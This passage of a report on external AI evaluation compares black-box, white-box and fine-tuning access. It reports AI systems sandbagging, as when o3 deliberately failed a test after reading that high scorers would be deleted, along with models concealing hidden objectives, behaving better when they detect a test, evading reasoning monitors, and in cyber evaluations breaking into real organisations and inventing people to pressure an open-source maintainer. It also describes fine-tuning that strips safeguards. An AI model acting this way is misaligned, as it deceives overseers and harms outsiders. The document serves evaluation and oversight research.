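| Steering | Pairs of contrasting prompts, little computing | Reading and changing activations |
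| Gradient search | A target output and many passes through the model | Gradients |

None of these four techniques requires the evaluator to have a copy of the weights. Auditors can instead have what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box access", an interface that lets them run whatever they like on a model that stays on the developer's servers. Keeping the model there greatly reduces the risk of theft. All four techniques need AL3, the top level of access on the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose, although a developer could let evaluators read activations without letting them change any.

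### Four teams and a hidden objective

Measuring whether access to a model's internals helps evaluators requires someone to hide something in the model and other people to look for it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports the best-known of these tests, which are called auditing games.

Marks and colleagues hid an objective in a language model that could plausibly arise by accident. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores answers as a stand-in for human raters, and reward models have faults. Marks and colleagues first trained the language model on documents describing invented faults, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these faults. The model learned to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly,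 and it also exploited faults that appeared only in the documents. Finally, they trained it to conceal this objective.

Four teams, who knew nothing about the model's objective or training, had up to three days to look for anything worrying. Three of them had the model's weights and training data. The fourth had no training data and could only talk to the model through an interface. The first three teams found the objective and the fourth did not, as Sheshadri and colleagues also recount. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its objective, and searches of the training data.

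This result is only weak evidence for white-box access, though people often cite it. If access had made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the interface team.

A larger problem is that the interface team lacked both the model's internals and its training data. No team had just one of the two, so we can't tell from the game which mattered, and giving evaluators internals is quite different for a developer from giving them training data. The training data included documents describing the very faults that the model was exploiting, so a team that searched for the right words could more or less read the answer. Real training data is unlikely to contain a description of the model's secret objective, although it might contain clues.

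The same researchers introduced a method that doesn't require access to internals. They had the model write the *user's* next message instead of its own reply. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may still reveal it when writing as somebody else.

Taylor and colleagues (2025) did find black-box access insufficient in a later game about models that deliberately underperform. But games with human players are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again.

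### A benchmark where internals added little

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the exercise as often as needed. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They implanted each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods, one more thorough than the other, to train the models not to confess.

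The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. In each run it could chat with the target and use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

| What the investigator had | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and a helper that has the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
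| Chat and a helper that has the model write the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Chat and a helper that writes the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box, and each uses a helper, another AI model that writes a varied batch of inputs, runs them all and returns the results. The helper seems essential, because without it the same three techniques did no better than chat (34.5–35.0%). The agent never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

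White-box tools helped with the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. The five white-box tools averaged 46.9% on this group, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned their behaviour from example conversations. On models with the more thorough training against confessing, they did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. On the hardest models, no tool of any kind beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

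For a mix of evaluators, though, a tool's average matters less than whether it finds what the others miss. Petri did worse than chat overall, but in 41 of 64 runs it found the model that defers to users, while chat found it in 17. So it matters whether the white-box tools were also better than others at finding particular problems.

The one promising case for access to internals is a model in the easiest group that is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone discusses specific legislation. Using chat, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs. It did so in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, which turned up features about AI governance and criticism of government, and in 14 with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. However, with two of the black-box tools with helpers, the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs.

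The reverse case is a model that gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this. When the helper had the model write the user's turn, the model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. From this, the agent worked out the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 on another. In the two cases that Sheshadri and colleagues describe in detail, the agent found nothing using internals that it missed with the best black-box tools.

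Part of the problem was the agent rather than the tools. For a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems. This was a very good hint, but the agent responded by asking generic questions about puzzles. The agent was Haiku 4.5, which was not a strong model even when the benchmark came out, and a stronger agent or a person might have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve.

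It isn't clear which way the artificial targets bias the comparison. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations that are unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which comparing activations from before and after training let an agent guess the subject of the training much better than prompting did. White-box tools might therefore do even worse on a flaw that arose naturally. But none of these models was trying to work out whether it was in a test, which is when people most expect internals to help.

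The easiest improvement for a developer to make is probably to give evaluators with black-box access control over the format of the model's input. Evaluators need that control to have the model continue raw text or write the user's turn, or to put words at the start of its answer. An ordinary chat interface doesn't provide it, and Charnock and colleagues don't list it at any of their three levels of access, though it would be easy to add to the lowest.

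### When a model knows that it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell tests from real use. A model with this ability can behave well for every evaluator who reads only its outputs, unless one of them builds a test the model doesn't recognise.

Models can already adjust their behaviour in this way. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which the model o3, while taking a chemistry test, found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

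In that case anyone who read the model's reasoning could see this. Reading the reasoning needs only black-box access, but it may be getting less informative. O'Brien reports that in UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. Opus 4.6 was not necessarily thinking about being tested when it didn't mention it. In separate work, UK AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, although both could tell tests from deployment when asked.

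OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar trend. It says Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, Astra succeeded. OpenAI had to ask for this behaviour, and Astra was better aligned than Sol in most of its tests, but OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

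Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), published in May with the nonprofit AVERI, bases its argument on this problem. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo edited o3's reasoning to see whether awareness of a test changed its behavior. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, so a tester who saw only the unedited runs would have underestimated the rate by nearly half. Inserting such passages in other runs lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

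Editing the reasoning works only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. For unwritten suspicions, Apollo relies on Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview. The model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words found signs of awareness in 6.5%. Anthropic also steered Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 away from representing their situation as a test, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased. The steering result is more convincing because the 6.5% figure depends on the tools interpreting the activations correctly.

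Apollo asks for access to a model's raw reasoning and activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks for steerable versions if the developer has made them for its own tests. More generally, it wants outside evaluators to have the same access as the developer's staff. Apollo would benefit from this access because its business is testing models for deception. But the measurements it cites come mostly from developers, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

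### Probes can mislead too

Apollo argues that a signal is harder to train out of a model's activations than out of its outputs. This is plausible, but evaluators may still be unable to read the signal reliably. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments in which deception probes did well at first, while a simple black-box monitor got worse as the tasks got harder. The probes also got worse when the experiments moved on to larger models, harder tasks and models with deliberately implanted flaws. The post adds that being able to interpret something inside a model doesn't show that doing so improves safety more than simpler checks on behaviour would.

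Even a good probe raises many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a model's 100,000 answers are deceptive, and that a probe catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 90 deceptive answers and 999 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve is real. That's fine if someone checks each flagged answer, which is much less work than checking all 100,000. But the flags alone would be a bad basis for announcing that the model is deceptive. If the probe flags nothing, the result is harder to interpret, since the probe may have learned to detect a kind of deception that this model doesn't use.

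Steering can also produce false leads. In *AuditBench*, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time looking into these confessions. That is a large part of why honesty steering did so much worse than plain chat.

These are reasons to treat internals as a source of leads to check against behaviour. The evidence that white-box evaluators miss different problems from other evaluators is patchy. *AuditBench* suggests that good black-box tools find most of the problems that white-box tools do, while the work on evaluation awareness suggests that they miss at least one.

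### What has changed since January 2026

Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no external evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model, and this remained true for much of the year. The white-box results that Apollo could cite in May came from Anthropic's own staff.

Since then Anthropic has pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access, and according to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive promised the same in response. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site environment, and one of the four assessors it names is Goodfire, an interpretability company. Such a company could do little without access to activations, so the January statement is probably out of date, at least for OpenAI. For evaluators who can't work on site, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes running white-box tests inside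 protected hardware, but the part that evaluators would use has been designed and not yet built.

What evaluators find will also depend on which tools they use. Training a sparse autoencoder on a frontier model is expensive, so an outside team will be tempted to borrow the developer's. Apollo's request for the developer's own steerable models suggests a similar reliance on the developer's tools. If several evaluators borrow the same autoencoder, they will all miss whatever its dictionary leaves out. Probes are cheap enough for each team to build its own, using examples that the other teams and the developer haven't seen.

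## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

An evaluator who can't read a model's activations may still be able to fine-tune it. The evaluator can then observe whether the model does the dangerous task, which is easier to check than the output of a probe. It is harder to tell whether the model could have done the task before fine-tuning.

### Forms of fine-tuning access

Developers can offer fine-tuning in at least four forms, which allow quite different tests:

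- *A filtered public interface.* Some developers let customers upload example conversations and then train a private copy of the model on them. If the developer screens the examples, the screen will tend to reject the ones about pathogens or hacking that an evaluator most needs.
- *Unfiltered supervised fine-tuning.* The evaluator supplies demonstrations, each pairing a task *x* with a good answer *y*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*(*y*|*x*), which makes the good answers more probable.
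- *Reinforcement learning.* The evaluator supplies tasks and a way to score answers, but no answers. The model tries each task many times, and training makes the attempts that scored well more probable.
- *A custom loss function.* The evaluator chooses the quantity that training minimises. For example, it could add a penalty for changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions, so that training alters little except the ability under test.

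### Why a few demonstrations can be enough

An evaluator who relies on prompting has to guess a prompt that works. With fine-tuning, the evaluator provides examples of good answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to match them. If the model already has the ability but it is suppressed, the easiest way to fit the examples is usually to remove the suppression. That change also affects similar tasks that were not in the examples.

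According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can produce up to half of the gain from fine-tuning. That few parameters can hardly store a new skill, so the model must have had most of it already.

### Models with a locked ability

Nobody knows what hidden abilities an ordinary model has, so researchers build models with a known hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password. The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

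On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Fine-tuning on one area of maths unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

However, training on a subject outside the lock did not work well. An evaluator whose interface accepts only harmless data might therefore be able to unlock a model that underperforms at everything, but probably not one that hides only its knowledge of biology.

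The demonstrations also have to be good. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, as demonstrations, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their real level. They pointed out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability without demonstrations. It did worse on maths, because the locked model so rarely produced a right answer that there was little to reward.

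Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared several elicitation techniques on password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. Prompting and fine-tuning both recovered hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, while steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code, so they recommended fine-tuning. The multiple-choice result is a caution, because fine-tuning can't show much advantage on a lock that prompting can already break. Greenblatt and colleagues had also not specifically tried to make their locks resist clever prompts.

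Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, repeated the test on eleven newer models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on school science questions. Le and colleagues also tried a white-box method, setting the activations along one direction to the value they take when the model answers honestly. This recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, so evaluators with either fine-tuning or activation access would have measured about the same capability in these locked models.

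Fine-tuning and the white-box method both largely failed against *circuit-breaking*, a harder lock that scrambles the model's internal representations whenever the password is absent. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap and the white-box method recovered nothing, although the models still performed well with the password. A developer that paid for both kinds of access would have received two reports that missed the hidden ability. These are small models with artificial locks, and nobody knows whether a frontier model would hide an ability in a similar way.

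Reinforcement learning can miss abilities because it can only reward what the model tries. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, to avoid good answers on certain tasks. One version wrote faulty code whenever the task loaded the evaluation software Inspect, passing about 20% of the tests, compared with about 65% otherwise. In the models where this avoidance was strong, reinforcement learning failed to recover the ability, but supervised fine-tuning recovered it within roughly 10 to 100 training steps.

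Supervised fine-tuning is still the most widely used elicitation method, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). But Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators can't use it when no one has examples to train on. If a model could find a new type of security flaw, no expert could write demonstrations of how to find it.

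### A direct comparison with attacks on the input

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B, which they had trained to "unlearn" hazardous biology using eight methods. They then tried to bring the knowledge back with five attacks on the model's input and six that tampered with its activations or weights. Some of the input attacks used gradients, so they were stronger than ordinary prompting.

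The table gives accuracy on four-option questions, where guessing scores 25%, for four of the eight methods.

| Unlearning method | Before any attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
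| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

An evaluator who attacked only the input of the model in the second row would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack. UK AISI then contributed attacks that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 models. The one method that held up well, shown in the last row, also badly damaged the model's general ability.

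Many of the eleven attacks in this experiment also partly repeated one another, since three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well they worked. The two fine-tuning attacks that used biology texts differed from the rest. When Che and colleagues tried to predict the worst result from any input attack, adding tampering attacks to a set of four predictors raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The improvement is real but modest, and it comes from a single small model.

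Le and colleagues also used representation rerouting for circuit-breaking. Fine-tuning overcame it here, but it resisted fine-tuning in their study, so whether fine-tuning succeeds may depend heavily on the details of the lock and the training.

### The gpt-oss experiment and its reviewers

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, so before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had skilled engineers and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, which cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero. Then they trained one version on biology with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges with access to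 a browser and a terminal.

In biology, scores rose a lot, mostly because the fine-tuned model stopped refusing and could search the web. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. The fine-tuned version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Fine-tuning revealed little additional hacking ability, because the original model never refused those tests. It improved the model's score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger model, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but neither added more than four percentage points. Most failures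 they saw were general, such as poor time management and giving up too soon.

The fine-tuned models did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" risk level. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have produced the worst case, because they had limited data, used simple harnesses, and did not restore the hazardous texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

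OpenAI had outsiders review this work rather than repeat it because, it says, the necessary infrastructure and expertise are rare outside the major AI companies. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, at first received a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on a different model, o4-mini. Its recommendations were in scope only if OpenAI could carry them out within 14 business days.

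METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, though METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on extra tests, and one of three requests for information. The review was useful. An earlier version of a biology benchmark had made models look too capable, so METR asked for checks on the benchmark, and OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. OpenAI also added training data that resembled the most important test, and published figures that help show whether a model refused a task or couldn't do it.

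A review like this can catch a bad benchmark, missing data or an unrealistic attacker, but it is much less likely to catch a bug in the training code or an ability that neither the developer nor the reviewers thought to test. METR also couldn't judge whether the results were close to a dangerous level, because OpenAI did not share its internal thresholds. When OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication, it asked METR to remove a reference to the confidential draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

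This requires a developer to share some documents, hold a few meetings and perhaps do extra training runs. In return, the developer gets independent criticism of an experiment it still runs itself.

### Did the training reveal the ability or teach it?

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes a model on 500 demonstrations of a dangerous task, and the model's score rises from 25% to 80%. The model may have been hiding the ability (sandbagging), or it may have learned the ability from the demonstrations. In the second case, a report of sandbagging would be a false alarm.

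Scores alone can't show whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden ability or created a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that the two cases can look identical before training, and that scores can improve with more data in both. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each reveal or create abilities, so the form of training doesn't settle the question either.

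Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much information the model takes in from the training data. Just before training on each example, they record how surprising the model finds the right answer, in bits. They add up these surprises and subtract what the final model would score on the same number of new examples:

excess description length = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *n* · *L*(θ\*)

Here ℓ is the surprise at example *i* under the weights just before training on it, *n* is the number of examples, and *L*(θ\*) is the final model's average surprise on new examples. Suppose two models start at chance on four-option questions, a surprise of 2 bits per answer, and end at 0.2 bits after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.2 bits after five examples, so it has absorbed about 9 bits. The other improves linearly throughout, so it has absorbed about 900. The first model almost certainly contained most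 of the answers before fine-tuning, and the second probably acquired them during it.

Real cases will be harder to judge, because a model may improve early on simply by learning the answer format, and a single example can sometimes reveal a general rule. The work is mostly theoretical and includes no cut-off above which an evaluator should conclude that fine-tuning taught the model the ability.

Evaluators can also use more ordinary controls:

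- *Train a weaker model on the same data.* If it also rises from 25% to 80%, the data probably taught the task. If it reaches only 30%, the first model probably had a head start. But weaker models also tend to learn more slowly, so this control leans towards finding hidden abilities that aren't there. A model of similar general skill, with no reason to hide anything, is a better comparison.
- *Test on facts that nobody could infer from the training examples.* If those come back too, training cannot have supplied them. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) separates hidden knowledge from removed knowledge, and its attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy for every unlearning method tested that left other abilities intact.
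- *Train very little.* Che and colleagues fine-tuned on biology papers, so they might have been reteaching what the models had lost. But a single update on 64 examples raised scores by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods, which is very fast for reteaching.
- *Train on poor answers.* Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Bad answers are unlikely to have taught the models much, so the training had probably loosened the lock.

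Even with controls, a large gain is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found gains after training somewhat useful for detecting sandbagging but prone to false positives.

### When the result matters for a closed model

An ability that appears only after fine-tuning may seem irrelevant if users can only send prompts to the model. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can elicit. In Che's experiments, the best input attack on the rerouted model reached 28%, compared with 66% for fine-tuning. Treating the fine-tuned score as a measure of what users could do would have greatly exaggerated the danger.

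An ability that fine-tuning reveals still matters because someone may later find another way to reach it. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory flaw) in a benchmark. With a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt. An evaluator who knows the ability exists can warn the developer not to assume that users won't find it.

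A model that acts on its own is a bigger worry, since it may use an ability that no person has managed to elicit. If someone steals the weights, or the developer sells fine-tuning access, users are no longer limited to prompts. Qi and colleagues (2023), cited by Che and colleagues, broke GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples.

| Threat | Ability that training revealed | Ability that training taught |
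|---|---|---|
| Attackers can fine-tune the model | Matters | Matters if they could get similar data |
| Attackers can only send prompts | Matters if a future prompt or harness might reach it | Matters little |
| The model may act on its own | Matters a great deal | Matters mainly if the model could learn the skill while working |

The false-alarm objection, that fine-tuning may teach a model a capability rather than reveal one it already had, matters most for a closed model with secure weights and no public fine-tuning. Evaluators of such a model should not report a fine-tuned score without a control. The distinction matters much less for an open-weight model, because an attacker can also use fine-tuning to teach it the capability.

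### What it costs

Fine-tuning can require little data. Published experiments have needed between one and a few thousand demonstrations, and Che and colleagues never used more than 128 examples or 16 training steps. Expert demonstrations take longer to produce. If a biologist needs an hour for each, 200 of them take 200 hours, or one week for five people. An evaluator can reuse the data on later models, as long as it doesn't leak into their training data.

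Supervised fine-tuning also takes little compute. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a model that uses 200 billion parameters at a time, ten passes over 500 demonstrations of 2,000 tokens each take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is about eight hours of work for one modern AI chip, although a model of that size would have to be spread over many chips. Reinforcement learning takes far more compute because the model has to generate its own attempts. Greenblatt and colleagues needed 32,000 attempts for one of their methods, and each attempt at a long hacking task might take hours. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker at the far end of the range, with a budget in the millions.

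Published accounts don't report how many hours engineers spent on fine-tuning. A reasonable guess is that fine-tuning for one ability would take two engineers two weeks if good demonstrations were already written, including work on a control model and time to fix failed runs. The developer would also need someone to run the training service and guard the resulting models, which may have lost their safeguards. Each new ability needs its own data and training, whereas evaluators can prompt one helpful-only model about many abilities, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out.

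Two weeks would fit within the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose for evaluators with fine-tuning access (AL2), but Apollo Research and UK AISI had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

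## What does deeper access cost in security, and what lowers the cost?

Most of the techniques described so far need little computing power, but developers hesitate to allow them, largely because an outsider with deep access, or someone who breaks into that outsider's systems, might steal the model or learn how to build one like it.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has tried to sort these risks by type of access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). The researchers held three online workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, from AI developers, evaluators, security firms, universities and elsewhere. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts. Google, which supported the project, has a stake in the subject, as do the evaluators who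 took part.

The resulting Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against types of harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a primary way to cause the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the harm noticeably easier, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. This table shows most of the matrix:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Copying its methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
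|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

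Stolen credentials are a medium risk for nearly every type of access and a high risk for access to computing infrastructure. Overall, Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest type of access and rate access to queries and evaluation results as the least risky.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Many of the examples behind them don't involve evaluators. Two "high" ratings can also refer to very different losses. Query access is rated "high" because it can be used to bypass safeguards, which developers ask red teams to do, whereas read access to internals is rated "high" because the whole model could be stolen.

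The top rating for changing internals depends on which copy of the model the evaluator changes. A backdoor in the copy that customers use would be very serious. But an evaluator can fine-tune a separate copy, which the developer deletes afterwards. The main danger is then that somebody steals a version whose safeguards the evaluator has trained away. That would still be serious, but the developer can guard against it in the same way as any other theft of weights.

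### How models and methods get out

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's permission, and the developer can't take them back. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If a developer sends copies to five evaluators, its security is roughly that of the least careful one. The LLaMA leak is a good argument against sending weights to anybody, but a much weaker one against letting people work on a model that stays with the developer.

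A thief can also make a rougher copy of a model by *distillation*, which means training another model on the first one's answers. This takes a great many queries but no deeper access. Evaluators also send many queries, so a thief using an evaluator's account might not stand out.

Something similar has already happened, though apparently not for distillation. In March 2026, a METR researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, and a software fault switched off the login check (METR, 2026). An attacker found the machine, asked an agent for its access key to a developer's models, and used the key for three weeks. The key gave access only to public models. The usage was worth about $600,000, although the developer had given METR the credits for free. METR didn't notice sooner partly because its evaluations routinely use huge amounts of text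 and produce strange errors, and because it wasn't paying for the usage.

In May, attackers who seemed to be after money, and perhaps access to frontier models, began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally left its unpublished data open to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to contain only material from non-sensitive models, but it also held some outputs from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had touched the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any private data.

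METR is a particularly attractive target for attackers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study that spring, along with some private information about how the companies used them. A serious breach at METR could therefore hurt all four developers. Using more evaluators, each with fewer secrets, would limit the damage from a single breach but give attackers more targets.

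The number of people with access can matter more than the number of organisations. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group reached Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The group guessed where the model was by using one member's access as an Anthropic contractor and details from an earlier leak at another company. Anthropic had officially limited Mythos to about 40 companies, but a security executive interviewed for the article thought that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. An evaluation team of five would add little to that number.

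Training methods can leak without a break-in, because an evaluator who knows them could reveal them in conversation. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, cite an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learned a developer's methods could save a lot of money. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about calendar entries appearing on meeting-room displays, and about telling people which models METR *doesn't* have, since listeners can then work out which ones it does have.

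### When the model goes beyond the test

The matrix covers harm that people cause or fail to prevent. Hurel and colleagues deliberately left out harm that starts with the model's own behaviour. Two months after they published, such harm became the most visible security problem in external evaluation.

In July 2026, UK AISI was testing seven models on simulated networks. It had given them internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It stopped the runs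 within about an hour of noticing suspicious traffic, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

Irregular had the opposite set-up. Its models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In four of the six, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude got into that company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents happened in April, and nobody noticed them until July.

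A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked a real website under the same circumstances. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that the badly chosen name had affected several of its customers. Several developers relied on one evaluator's test environment, so one mistake affected them all. Irregular adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It also says that it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation.

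None of this required access to internals or fine-tuning. The models were available through ordinary black-box access with some filters off, which developers already allow, and the people harmed were outsiders who had not agreed to take part. Each additional hacking evaluator therefore adds another test environment that somebody has to isolate and monitor, whatever the access tier. Developers have the same problem with their own tests. The Hugging Face incident, which prompted Anthropic's search, began when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated.

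### How exposure grows with the number of evaluators

Suppose that each organisation with deep access has a chance *p* of a serious breach in any one year, and that the breaches are independent. The chance that *k* organisations all avoid one is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 2%, the yearly risk is 2.0% with one organisation and 7.8% with four. The 2% is an assumption, as nobody has published a real figure. When *p* is small, the total risk is close to *k* times *p*, so each additional organisation adds nearly as much risk as the first. But a fourth evaluator with the same blind spot as the others adds almost no evidence. This is a fairly strong argument for giving deep access to one or two evaluators and black-box access to the rest.

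The formula doesn't apply if the evaluators share an environment. Suppose all four work on the developer's premises, on one system with a 1% yearly chance of a breach, and each organisation's staff add a separate 0.5% chance of leaking something. The total is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.995⁴, or about 3.0%, instead of 7.8%. These numbers are also invented, but they show why developers would prefer to have evaluators work on site. However, a single breach of the shared system might expose everything at once.

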